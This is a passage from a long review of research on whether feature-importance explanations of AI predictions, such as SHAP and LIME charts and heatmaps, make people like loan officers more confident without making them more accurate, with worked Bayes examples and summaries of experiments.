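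The chart justifies raising confidence from 70% to about 72%. If the officer follows the model on these applications and feels 85% sure, she is overconfident by about 13 percentage points. If only 30% of the wrong predictions had plausible charts, the same calculation would give 0.63/0.72, or 87.5%, and her 85% would be slightly too low.

The table shows what happens over 1,000 applications.

| Wrong predictions that look plausible | Chart | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Share right |
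|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Plausible | 630 | 240 | 72% |
| 80% | Odd | 70 | 60 | 54% |
| 30% | Plausible | 630 | 90 | 87.5% |
| 30% | Odd | 70 | 210 | 25% |

In the top half of the table, the model is more likely to be right than wrong even when its chart looks odd. An officer with no other information should therefore always follow the model, and she will be right on 700 applications, the same number as without charts. In the bottom half, she should overrule the model whenever the chart looks odd, which makes her right on 840.

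The model is right 700 times in both halves, so the charts can't justify more confidence in its predictions overall. Any extra confidence in the predictions with plausible charts has to come with less confidence in the others. The officer also can't read the 80% or the 30% off her screen. To find them, she would have to record which charts looked plausible and then wait to see who repaid.

### Why a wrong prediction can have a tidy chart

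SHAP divides up the model's output, whether that output is right or wrong. Covert and colleagues list a related method, LossSHAP, that divides up the prediction's error instead. An officer would find that much more useful, but no one can calculate the error until the applicant has either repaid or defaulted.

The display can make a wrong prediction look even more clear-cut. In the job centres that Wan and colleagues studied, the model used 95 features, but counsellors saw only six. For a "high" risk rating, they saw the six that had raised the risk most, and for a "low" rating, the six that had lowered it most. Only "medium" ratings came with both kinds. So when the model wrongly rated a jobseeker as high risk, the counsellor saw six reasons for the rating and none of the features that counted against it.

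The features are also familiar, so a low income looks like a sensible reason for predicting default even when the applicant will repay. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example with text. An AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme. The highlighted words are positive, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible.

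### Bad models, unfaithful explanations and unusual cases

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed, while plausibility is how convincing a reader finds it. Neither guarantees that the prediction is right. A plausible chart can accompany a wrong prediction for three reasons.

The explanation may accurately describe a bad model. Suppose that many past borrowers at one branch defaulted because of a dishonest broker, who has since left. The model learns to penalise the branch, and the chart accurately shows a long bar for it. An officer who remembers those defaults may think the bar makes sense. Such a model can do well in testing. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes how models reach high accuracy through shortcuts like this and then usually fail when conditions change.

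A plausible explanation may be unfaithful to the model. Wan and colleagues describe a model with several features that depend on a protected attribute, such as age. Including those features can push the attribute down the SHAP ranking even though it is the root cause of the prediction, so the reader sees a list of unobjectionable reasons.

The explanation may also be faithful to a good model whose prediction is wrong because the case is unusual. For example, the model has no input for the applicant's signed contract to sell her house, so it predicts default from her debt and late payments, and the chart correctly shows that it used those factors. Fok and Weld add that many outcomes depend partly on chance, so even the best possible model would make some errors that no explanation could reveal.

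A lender can retrain a bad model or replace a poor explanation method. In an unusual case, though, the loan officer needs information about the applicant that the model doesn't have.

### Tests with planted faults

Researchers can test whether explanations expose faulty models by building faulty models on purpose. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of a single class. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. A model counted as faulty if adding the planted signal to a clean image moved the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time. With a normal model, this happened less than 10% of the time.

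The researchers then compared heatmaps from four attribution methods with an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the planted signal. On their similarity scale, two random images score close to 0, and anything above 0.75 is high. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, heatmaps from the faulty model highlighted it, scoring between 0.65 and 0.81. But heatmaps from the normal model, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the same images. A highlighted tag is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than it appears. All the methods performed poorly with the background blur.

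Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heatmaps of such images don't reveal the fault, but their results seem less decisive. For three of the four methods, the faulty and normal models' heatmaps of these images had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on the paper's own scale. The fault did change the heatmaps, then, but in practice an engineer has no fault-free copy of the model to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputed the conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect spurious correlations that nobody knew about in advance.

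Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among those not warned about spurious signals, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 without explanations and 3 with heatmaps. The heatmaps made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model. Among those who were warned, the median with heatmaps was also 3.

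Newer tests rely less on a person inspecting one explanation at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attributions across a whole data set, and compares these rankings statistically across several models. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers for shortcuts using their predictions instead of attributions. If exclamation marks usually go with positive reviews, for example, the screening step checks whether the classifier mislabels negative reviews as positive more often when they contain exclamation marks. Both tests need a large data set, which a developer may have, so an officer with only one applicant's chart can't run them.

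*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for individual explanations. It examined language models' wrong answers on four benchmarks, using attribution heatmaps to show which input words favoured the wrong output over the right one. On three of the benchmarks, the heatmap alone showed what had gone wrong in most cases. In one example, a small model gave too little weight to the word "comma" in its instructions, while a larger model weighted it properly.

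However, the analysts already knew the right answers and looked only at failures. They could estimate how often a wrong answer has a revealing heatmap, but not how often a right answer has one that looks just as odd, and the Bayes calculation depends on both rates. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) also starts from known errors, and traces one of them, a sheep misclassified as a dog, partly to a training image that contained both animals. Tracing a known error helps a developer repair a model, but an officer doesn't yet know which predictions are wrong.

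### When explanations disagree

The officer's chart would often look different if the lender had chosen another explanation method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had come across methods that disagreed about the same prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not the second. But both explanations were of the same prediction, so it was equally likely to be right whichever one was shown.

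Krishna and colleagues compared six methods. The methods disagreed more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 features each, than on data about 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels.

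The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting charts to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. In 32% of cases, the reason they gave was that one chart fitted their intuition better. Choosing this way makes plausibility less informative. Suppose the officer has two methods, and each produces a plausible chart for 90% of right predictions and 80% of wrong ones, as in the first example. She accepts a prediction as well explained if either chart looks plausible. If the two charts vary independently, at least one will look plausible for 99% of right predictions and 96% of wrong ones. Her justified confidence in the prediction then falls from 72% to 71%, close to what it was before she saw any charts.

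*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more. The officer would then see fewer conflicting explanations, but the added agreement wouldn't make the model's predictions more likely to be right.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, examined 24 data sets and found that models with identical predictions can have substantially different attributions, especially when the models are of different types. Each chart may be faithful to its own model. But models with identical predictions are right about the same applicants, so a more sensible-looking chart can't be a sign of a better prediction.

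When two correlated features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models may rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no method can then rank all the features in a way that is both faithful to each model and stable across models.

### What a bar implies about the model

Even a correctly calculated bar may not support the conclusion that a reader draws from it. Suppose two models use only the applicant's debt. Both give a 50% risk for a debt of 20,000, and both average 30% over all applicants, so SHAP shows a bar of +20 points for both. In the first model, the risk keeps rising with debt, while in the second it peaks at a debt of 15,000 and falls as debt grows beyond that. If an applicant who owes 20,000 pays off 1,000, her predicted risk goes down in the first model and up in the second.

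Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general among methods that are both complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the bars add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline set of cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's bar depends only on that feature's effect.

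Imagine a rule that reads only the bars and decides whether the model has some behaviour near this case, such as a risk that rises with debt. Sensitivity is the chance that the rule detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance that it correctly reports its absence. Taking the least favourable model for each,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin flip scores exactly 1. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes its output for very different people until the bar reaches any chosen size. This works only if the model is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, and the baseline includes people unlike the applicant. For a purely linear model, the bars do reveal the behaviour.

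Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether their worst-case theorem matters in ordinary use. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but there was no way to know in advance when.

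Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the input and running it again. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's sensitivity to ten pixels of a watermark over 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. Testing a single debt figure would take far fewer runs. These tests would show the officer how the model responds to debt, but not whether this applicant will repay.

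### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation lets a person verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Finding a path may take a long time, but anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. The path is useful even if the AI found its answer in a different way. If the path does cross a wall, though, the maze may still have a way out.

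Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let a reader check the prediction. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm the answer. The highlighting in the film review looks much the same, but the reader still has to read the rest of the review to check the prediction.

In support of their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments, covering tasks from lending to maze solving. In five, explanations helped people and AI together do better than either did alone. Fok and Weld judged that the explanations in all five let people check the answer, and none of the five used feature-importance explanations. They made these judgments about results that were already published, so the pattern fits their theory but isn't an independent test of it.

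A loan officer can check some of the inputs to a prediction, but not whether the applicant will default next year. A long bar for late payments in the explanation's chart gives her a reason to make sure the payments belong to this applicant. This catches errors in the file, but she still has to predict what the applicant will do.

Defenders of feature-importance explanations reply that an odd attribution can reveal an error to someone with the right knowledge. Fok and Weld accept that this can happen. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights an artifact outside the lung, a radiologist can see that something is wrong before she knows whether the patient has cancer. They also discuss other researchers' framework, in which knowledge of a task, such as where the prostate lies in a scan, helps people spot a model's errors.

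Fok and Weld doubt that this happens often enough to improve most decisions, because models frequently make mistakes for credible reasons. A model can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer. In the table of 1,000 applications, the 240 or 90 wrong predictions with plausible charts are the credible mistakes, and the 70 right predictions with odd charts are the correct answers a person might reject.

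The disagreement is therefore partly about how large these numbers are, and they probably vary widely between tasks. A radiologist knows where a tumour can be, so many bad reasons will look odd to her. Nearly every feature in a loan file has some bearing on repayment, so few charts will look odd to a loan officer. When the radiologist finds a bad reason, she learns not to rely on the prediction, but she still has to diagnose the patient herself.

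## Why do people feel surer after seeing an explanation?

A plausible chart may justify only a small rise in the loan officer's confidence. If she feels much surer than that, something other than evidence must be responsible. Researchers have proposed several causes. She may mistake understanding the chart for understanding the model. She may feel surer just because she has more information. Being given any reason at all may reassure her. Or the chart may match what she already believes about borrowers. All of these causes could affect the same person, but they would lead to different experimental results, so experiments can help to separate them.

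### Mistaking a readable chart for an understood model

People tend to overestimate how deeply they understand the way things work. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, and then to write out how the devices worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain them. According to a summary of the research by Chromik and colleagues, the illusion is stronger for causal systems like these than for facts, procedures or film plots. People notice at once when they don't know the capital of a country, but someone who can name the parts of a device easily assumes that she also knows how they work together, and she has no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain.

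The officer's chart shows that debt added 30 points to the prediction and late payments added 20. She mistakes this for knowing how the model reaches its predictions, including how it combines debt and late payments. Because she thinks she understands the model, she expects to notice its mistakes. When she notices none, she becomes surer of the prediction and of her decision to refuse the loan.

In 2021, Chromik and colleagues tested the early steps of this account on their fictional lending platform. Participants rated their understanding of the model on a seven-point scale. A 1 meant they could name the model's features, a 4 meant they knew which features mattered more, and a 7 meant they knew the exact effect of each value and how the features interacted. The crowd workers first studied a table of predictions without explanations. Then they and the moderated participants explored the SHAP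 shading, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model worked, took the eight-question test, and saw their scores. They rated their understanding again after each step.

| Average rating after | Moderated participants | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
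| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 25 of the 40 moderated participants and 77 of the 107 crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had just after exploring the explanations. The lower ratings were justified, since the two groups averaged 2.85 and 2.66 correct answers out of eight, and guessing would have produced 1.86.

The moderated participants lowered their ratings when they tried to write an explanation, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants had. The crowd workers barely changed theirs until they saw their results. They had also spent less time exploring the explanations, an average of 3.8 minutes compared with 9.8 in the moderated sessions. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining a model to yourself corrects the illusion only if you make the effort. The crowd workers' answers were less accurate than the moderated participants', but on average the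 crowd workers were more confident in their answers.

These results show that people overrated their understanding, but not that SHAP was the main cause. The crowd workers already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanation. The shading added 0.42 points, and some of that may have come from the extra time with the data. No group took the test after seeing only predictions, so we can't tell whether such a group would have lowered its ratings just as far. If it had, that would count against the idea that the explanations created the illusion. People who learn that they got three out of eight questions right will probably lower their ratings whatever they saw before.

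People also infer things from charts that the charts don't show. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study of 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predicted a person's risk of disease. One was a bar chart that showed how important each feature was to the model overall, but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. For each explanation, participants marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and the explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them.

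With the bar chart, 68% of participants correctly judged the statement that the chart gave enough information to judge, for example that the model used all seven features and relied most on glucose. Other statements went beyond what the chart showed, for example that a higher body mass index and more insulin would increase the predicted risk. The chart didn't show the direction of any effect, so the right answer was "cannot infer". Fewer than 39% of participants chose it, and random guessing would have been right 33% of the time.

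Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Those who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered wrongly when the bar chart had the information needed to judge the statement, but less confident when the chart left that information out.

Participants might instead have chosen "cannot infer" because they felt unsure, which would make the correct answers look less confident. Xuan and colleagues checked whether less confident people chose that option more often, and found little difference. The quarter of participants with the lowest confidence chose it an average of 1.95 times out of eight, compared with 1.875 for everyone. But this comparison between people can't rule out that each person chose "cannot infer" on the statements they felt least sure about.

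Participants found the bar chart easier to understand than a printout of the model, but they were also more likely to misread it. The loan officer's chart does show direction, so she wouldn't make the same mistake. She could make a similar one by assuming that her applicant's risk would fall by 20 points without the late payments.

### More information, more confidence

Long before SHAP values existed, psychologists found that extra information can raise confidence without improving accuracy. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 clinical psychologists and psychology students a real patient's case history in four parts. After each part, they answered the same 25 five-option questions about the patient and stated their confidence as a percentage.

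| Instalments read | Correct | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 33.2% | 7.2 points |
| 2 | 23.0% | 39.2% | 16.2 points |
| 3 | 28.4% | 46.0% | 17.6 points |
| 4 | 27.8% | 52.8% | 25.0 points |

Paul Slovic found much the same with eight experienced horse-race handicappers in 1973. They predicted the winners of past races with five pieces of information per horse, then with 10, 20 and 40. They picked the winner about 17% of the time regardless of how much information they had. Their confidence was about 19% with five pieces of information, close to their accuracy, but rose to over 30% with 40.

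Oskamp's judges answered the same questions four times, so repetition alone might have made them surer. Crystal Hall, Lynn Ariss and Alexander Todorov avoided this problem in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) by comparing separate groups. In four experiments, people predicted the results of professional basketball games from each team's record and the half-time score, and half of them also saw the teams' names. Basketball fans who saw the names were more confident but less accurate, and they earned less when they bet real money. Seeing the names led them to favour familiar teams and rely less on the statistics, which were the better guide.

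According to this account, the loan officer can grow surer even if she has no illusions about the model. Each bar gives her another detail to fit into a story about the applicant. The story feels more complete as she adds details, and she takes that feeling as a sign that she is right. Her accuracy improves only if the details help predict repayment.

The comparison is imperfect, because Oskamp's later instalments contained new facts about the patient, and the team names were new facts about the game. The officer's chart only shows how the model used the debt and late payments already in the applicant's file. A researcher could test whether more of this information makes people surer by showing them two, six or 20 bars for the same prediction. If people were no surer with 20 bars than with two, the amount of information could hardly explain their confidence.

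Showing more bars could make people less sure if the bars point in different directions. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to think aloud as they used LIME explanations. A few participants thought a prediction was unreliable when the evidence for and against it was evenly balanced.

### A reason with no content

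*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment in which someone asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% agreed. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed, almost the same share as for a real reason. Psychologists call such an empty reason placebic, after the placebo pill.

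In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues had thirty people use a software prototype that recommended food. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw empty ones that gave no information about how the recommendation was made. The groups that saw real and empty explanations reported similar levels of trust.

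If the officer reacts in this way, what the bars show hardly matters. She sees that the prediction comes with an explanation, assumes that a prediction that can be explained is well founded, and trusts it more. That makes her surer of a decision that agrees with it.

However, the food study is weak evidence for this. It had only about ten people per group, so the researchers could have missed a sizeable difference between two kinds of explanation. It also measured trust in the system, not confidence in a decision. The officer might rely on the system more because she trusts it more, or because she feels it shares responsibility for the outcome, without being any surer of her decision.

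The photocopier experiment also suggests that an empty reason is less persuasive when the request is larger. When the person asking had 20 pages to copy, 24% of people agreed with or without the reason. People seem to pay more attention to a reason when they have more to lose by agreeing. A loan officer deciding on a large loan has more at stake than someone choosing lunch, so may look more closely at an explanation.

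The simplest evidence against this account would be that people respond to what an explanation contains. If only its presence mattered, a long bar for one feature would affect them the same way as a long bar for another.

### A chart that agrees with the reader

The officer already has opinions about borrowers when she looks at the chart. If she believes that debt leads to default and sees a long bar for debt, the chart seems to confirm her belief. It may also make her more willing to accept the prediction, because the model appears to use debt the same way she does.

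Chen and colleagues recorded people making comparisons of this kind. Their 26 participants were mostly experienced with machine learning, and 42% considered themselves experts. Some judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the others guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then the same cases again with an AI's predictions. Eight predictions came with LIME explanations and eight with similar past cases. The AI was wrong on three predictions in each set of eight.

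Participants checked whether the features and their weights made sense to them. One who knew little about a person's occupation spent a long time on the chart, remarked "Doesn't seem unbelievable to me", and felt more comfortable relying on the AI. The participant had found nothing to object to, which is much easier than finding evidence that the prediction was right.

Other participants came up with their own reasons why an explanation made sense. In one case, the AI predicted that someone was a professor but highlighted medical words. The participant decided that the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted both the explanation and the prediction. Someone who interprets explanations this generously will find most of them plausible, including those for wrong predictions.

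In 31 cases, a participant answered correctly alone and then saw a wrong AI prediction with a LIME explanation. In 18 of these, the participant switched to the AI's answer. Chen and colleagues used the recordings to work out why participants switched.

| What the participant expressed | Switches to the AI's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Too unsure of the answer to disagree | 8 |
| Agreement with the explanation | 6 |
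| Disagreement with the explanation | 4 |

Agreement therefore accounts for only a third of these switches. Four participants disagreed with the explanation but still followed the AI. Neither agreement nor an illusion of understanding easily explains their choice, since they had found the reasons poor. They may have deferred to the AI.

The study by Chen and colleagues can't show how much the explanations contributed, because no group saw the predictions without them. Some participants whose strong first impression matched the prediction decided quickly, sometimes without looking at the explanation. They were agreeing with the prediction, but a researcher who saw only their final answers might wrongly credit the explanation. The study also relied on what people said and decided, not on confidence ratings.

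*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) included a group that saw predictions without explanations. In one of its two experiments, 607 people recruited through Prolific played an investment game. For each borrower, participants could keep 10 units of money or lend them. Those who lent ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people whose repayment decisions the researchers had collected earlier. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience, competitiveness and agreeableness.

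Everyone first made ten decisions alone. For the next 20, they saw an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and about half of them also saw LIME bars for the ten traits. Finally, they judged the first ten borrowers again without help. In an earlier version of *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) reported that the AI was right about 69.8% of these borrowers and that the session took about 27 minutes.

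Participants had no reliable access to their own reasoning, so the researchers inferred it from their decisions by calculating how strongly each trait predicted whether a participant would lend. The LIME bars showed that competitiveness counted heavily against repayment. People who saw the bars gave competitiveness 240% more weight, an increase the researchers attribute to the explanations. The weight given to patience, which counted in favour of repayment, rose by 95%. Participants had initially given the most weight to agreeableness, but the bars showed it to be nearly irrelevant, and its weight fell by 45%.

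These changes are strong evidence that the content of a reason matters, not only its presence. People read the bars and acted on them. They also gave 27% less weight to the AI's overall prediction than people who saw no bars, whereas a reassuring but empty reason should have made them follow it more.

Once the AI was gone, participants who had seen the bars still gave extra weight to competitiveness and patience, in line with their initial beliefs. But they went back to their original weight for agreeableness, which the bars had contradicted. The explanations had a lasting effect only on the beliefs they confirmed.

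The stronger beliefs made people's decisions worse. While the AI was available, participants made the choice that earned them the most money in 57.5% of decisions with explanations, compared with 63.1% with predictions alone. The gap came mainly from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of these borrowers would repay, participants refused to lend 46.5% of the time with explanations and 21.2% of the time without them.

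One likely cause is that people counted the same fact twice. The AI's repayment prediction already included the borrower's competitiveness, which the other traits had outweighed. Participants saw the long bar against the borrower and marked the borrower down for competitiveness again.

People can also become overconfident by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the loan officer starts with even odds of default and knows from experience that a debt this large triples the odds. That makes the odds 3 to 1, or a 75% chance of default. If she then sees a long bar for debt, treats it as separate evidence and triples the odds again, she gets 9 to 1, or 90%. But the bar reflects the same debt figure she has already used, so she should have stayed at 75%.

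In the other experiment, Bauer and colleagues tested agreement more directly, with 153 experts from the German property industry. The experts first estimated how much a balcony, a location in Frankfurt or Cologne, and the local share of Green voters raised or lowered an apartment's listing price, in euros per square metre. They then priced eight apartments without help, with an AI's price predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values in euros. Afterwards, they repeated their estimates.

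Experts who saw SHAP values changed their beliefs by an average of €299, compared with about €165 for each of the other groups. Their beliefs moved towards the SHAP values. When a SHAP value had the same sign as the expert's earlier belief (for example, if both were positive for a balcony's effect on price), it had about 50% more influence on the final belief than when the signs differed. This difference did not appear for beliefs in which the expert had expressed low confidence.

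Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and argue that someone who followed Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it matched her beliefs. That holds if she already knows how reliable the AI is. If she doesn't, an explanation that contradicts something she has good reason to believe is also evidence that the AI is unreliable, so she can reasonably give it less weight. An estate agent who has sold hundreds of apartments with balconies should be suspicious of a model that associates balconies with lower prices. People do learn more from explanations that match their beliefs, but not all of this has to be a mistake. The case for a mistake is stronger in the investment game, where the strengthened belief led people to turn down borrowers who would have repaid.

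### From understanding the model to confidence in a decision

Researchers have tested only some of these accounts with feature-importance displays, and they have rarely measured confidence in a decision when they did.

| Proposed cause | Main evidence | Feature-importance display? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of understanding | Chromik and colleagues; Xuan and colleagues | Yes | Perceived understanding, and confidence in answers about the model or chart |
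| Amount of information | Oskamp; Slovic; Hall and colleagues | No | Confidence in people's own judgments |
| Presence of a reason | Langer and colleagues; Eiband and colleagues | No | Compliance and trust |
| Agreement with prior beliefs | Chen and colleagues; Bauer and colleagues | Yes | Spoken reasoning, decisions and beliefs about features |

The clearest evidence that more information raises confidence more than accuracy comes from studies of case histories, horse races and basketball. Applying it to SHAP charts assumes that people react to information about a model as they do to new facts about a patient or a team. The experiments that used such charts show that people overrate their understanding and give too much weight to features they already believed were important. Both tendencies plausibly make people surer of their decisions, but this is mostly an inference.

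Perceived understanding and confidence can also change in opposite directions. If the chart shows the officer that the model uses only debts and payment history, she may feel that she understands it better but be less sure about refusing the loan, because the model ignores the house sale. In the investment game, participants with and without explanations expected the AI to be correct about equally often (71.8% and 70.6%), but those with explanations gave its predictions less weight.

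In December 2025, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues wrote that little was known about whether explanations affect how people judge their own ability at a task. Researchers could test the illusion of understanding by giving two groups of loan officers the same predictions and charts, and having one group explain the model in writing before deciding on any loans. If the writing lowered that group's ratings of their understanding but left their confidence in each loan decision unchanged, the illusion could not be what was making them sure.

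## Do explanations raise confidence without raising accuracy?

In one small experiment from 2026, explanations appeared to make students surer of their answers to visual puzzles without making those answers more accurate. Three other experiments, one from 2020 and two from 2026, found no detectable difference in confidence between decisions made with explanations and decisions made with only the AI's output. That comparison matters because a prediction alone can make people surer.

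### Three answers to each puzzle

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave puzzles of a kind often found in intelligence tests to 27 master's students with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing. The solver works out the pattern and picks the missing panel from eight options. The students earned 10 shekels for each correct answer, but their pay didn't depend on their confidence ratings.

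For each puzzle, participants first chose an option on their own and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their choice and their rating. Finally, they saw an explanation and could change both again. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

Participants became more confident after seeing the AI's explanation, but not more accurate. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, then was 48.8% after they saw the explanation, a change that was not statistically significant (p = 0.960). Their confidence started at 3.66, was 3.61 after the answer, and rose to 3.81 after the explanation, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.010).

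The confidence ratings seem to reflect how sure people felt. Participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they had rated their confidence at 1, and 35.9% of the time when they had rated it at 5.

A rise of 0.20 on a five-point scale is small, and participants didn't all share it. Cohen and colleagues measured agreement between participants with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the three stages rank in the same order for everyone and 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. It was 0.70 for accuracy and only 0.13 for confidence. Most participants did better once they had seen the AI's answer, but their confidence changed in different ways, or hardly at all.

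For a rough estimate of overconfidence, we can assume that 1 means 0%, 5 means 100%, and the steps between them are equal.

| Stage | Correct | Confidence (1–5) | Confidence as a percentage | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 | 66.5% | 29.5 points |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 | 65.3% | 15.5 points |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 | 70.3% | 21.5 points |

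With this conversion, participants were most overconfident when they worked alone. Seeing the AI's answer made them more accurate, which cut their overconfidence by almost half, but it rose again by six points at the explanation stage. If a rating of 1 instead means 12.5%, the chance of guessing right among eight options, each figure in the last column goes up by about four points and the pattern stays the same. Whether the explained AI looks harmful therefore depends on the comparison, because people were less overconfident with it than with no AI but more overconfident than with the AI's answer alone.

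### What a third look might do by itself

Participants saw an explanation when they looked at the puzzle for the third time. Cohen and colleagues had no group that answered a third time without an explanation, so part or all of the rise could come from another chance to think. Oskamp's study of clinical judgments had the same weakness.

A second look didn't raise confidence, which counts against this possibility. But participants also saw the AI's answer at that point, and it often contradicted their own. Each participant worked through two blocks of up to eight puzzles, and a block ended after the participant had disagreed with the AI four times. The 27 participants could therefore disagree with it at most 216 times, and the researchers analysed 206 disagreements, so nearly everyone reached the limit or came close. Learning that a fairly reliable AI has chosen a different panel could easily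 lower someone's confidence enough to hide any gain from looking again. Participants met no new contradiction at the third stage, and they may simply have settled on an answer.

To test this, a researcher could replace the explanation with a pause of the same length on some of the puzzles. If confidence rose as much after the pause, the explanations would not be the cause. Cohen and colleagues ran a follow-up puzzle experiment with 100 students that included a group shown only the AI's answers. But they asked participants about understanding, clarity and trust instead of confidence, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations raised confidence.

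The averages also don't show which answers people became surer about. Confidence could have risen by 0.20 points on every answer, which would have made the ratings no more useful than before. But because just under half of the final answers were right, the average would have risen by the same amount if confidence had risen by 0.41 on the right answers and not at all on the wrong ones. Participants would then have become better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and a teammate could have made good use of their ratings.

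### Heatmaps and written reasons in one average

Participants saw heatmaps, the feature-importance explanations, in one block of puzzles and written explanations in the other. To make a heatmap, the researchers moved a black square of 20 by 20 pixels across each of the 16 images in a puzzle, eight from the grid and eight from the answer options. At each position, they recorded how much the model's score for its chosen answer changed. The areas where the score changed most got the strongest colours, whether it rose or fell. So, unlike a SHAP chart, the heatmap showed which areas mattered but not whether they counted for or against the answer.

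Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older language model made by Anthropic, generated the written explanations. The researchers asked it to choose the best answer and describe the logic in three or four lines, then showed participants the unedited text. Claude solved 10 of the 16 puzzles, so six of its explanations supported wrong answers.

Cohen and colleagues report confidence for heatmaps and text combined, so the 0.20 rise can't be attributed to either one. They also combined the two when they checked whether explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. In the 98 decisions where the AI was wrong, participants gave the right answer 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. In the 108 decisions where it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% before the explanation to 62.0% after it, a drop of three correct answers.

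It's a little surprising that the written explanations didn't help more, because a puzzle's answer can be checked. If the text states that the number of triangles increases by one in each row, the solver can count them. Under Fok and Weld's theory, such an explanation should help people catch errors. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words into relations between shapes takes extra mental effort. The text may also have helped too little to detect among 27 people, or the heatmaps may have done enough harm to hide its benefit.

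### Rules that left confidence unchanged

Alufaisan and colleagues ran an experiment on income and reoffending in January 2020. Unlike the three-stage experiment, it included a group that saw predictions without explanations. The researchers expected their explanations, which were short rules, to make people more confident.

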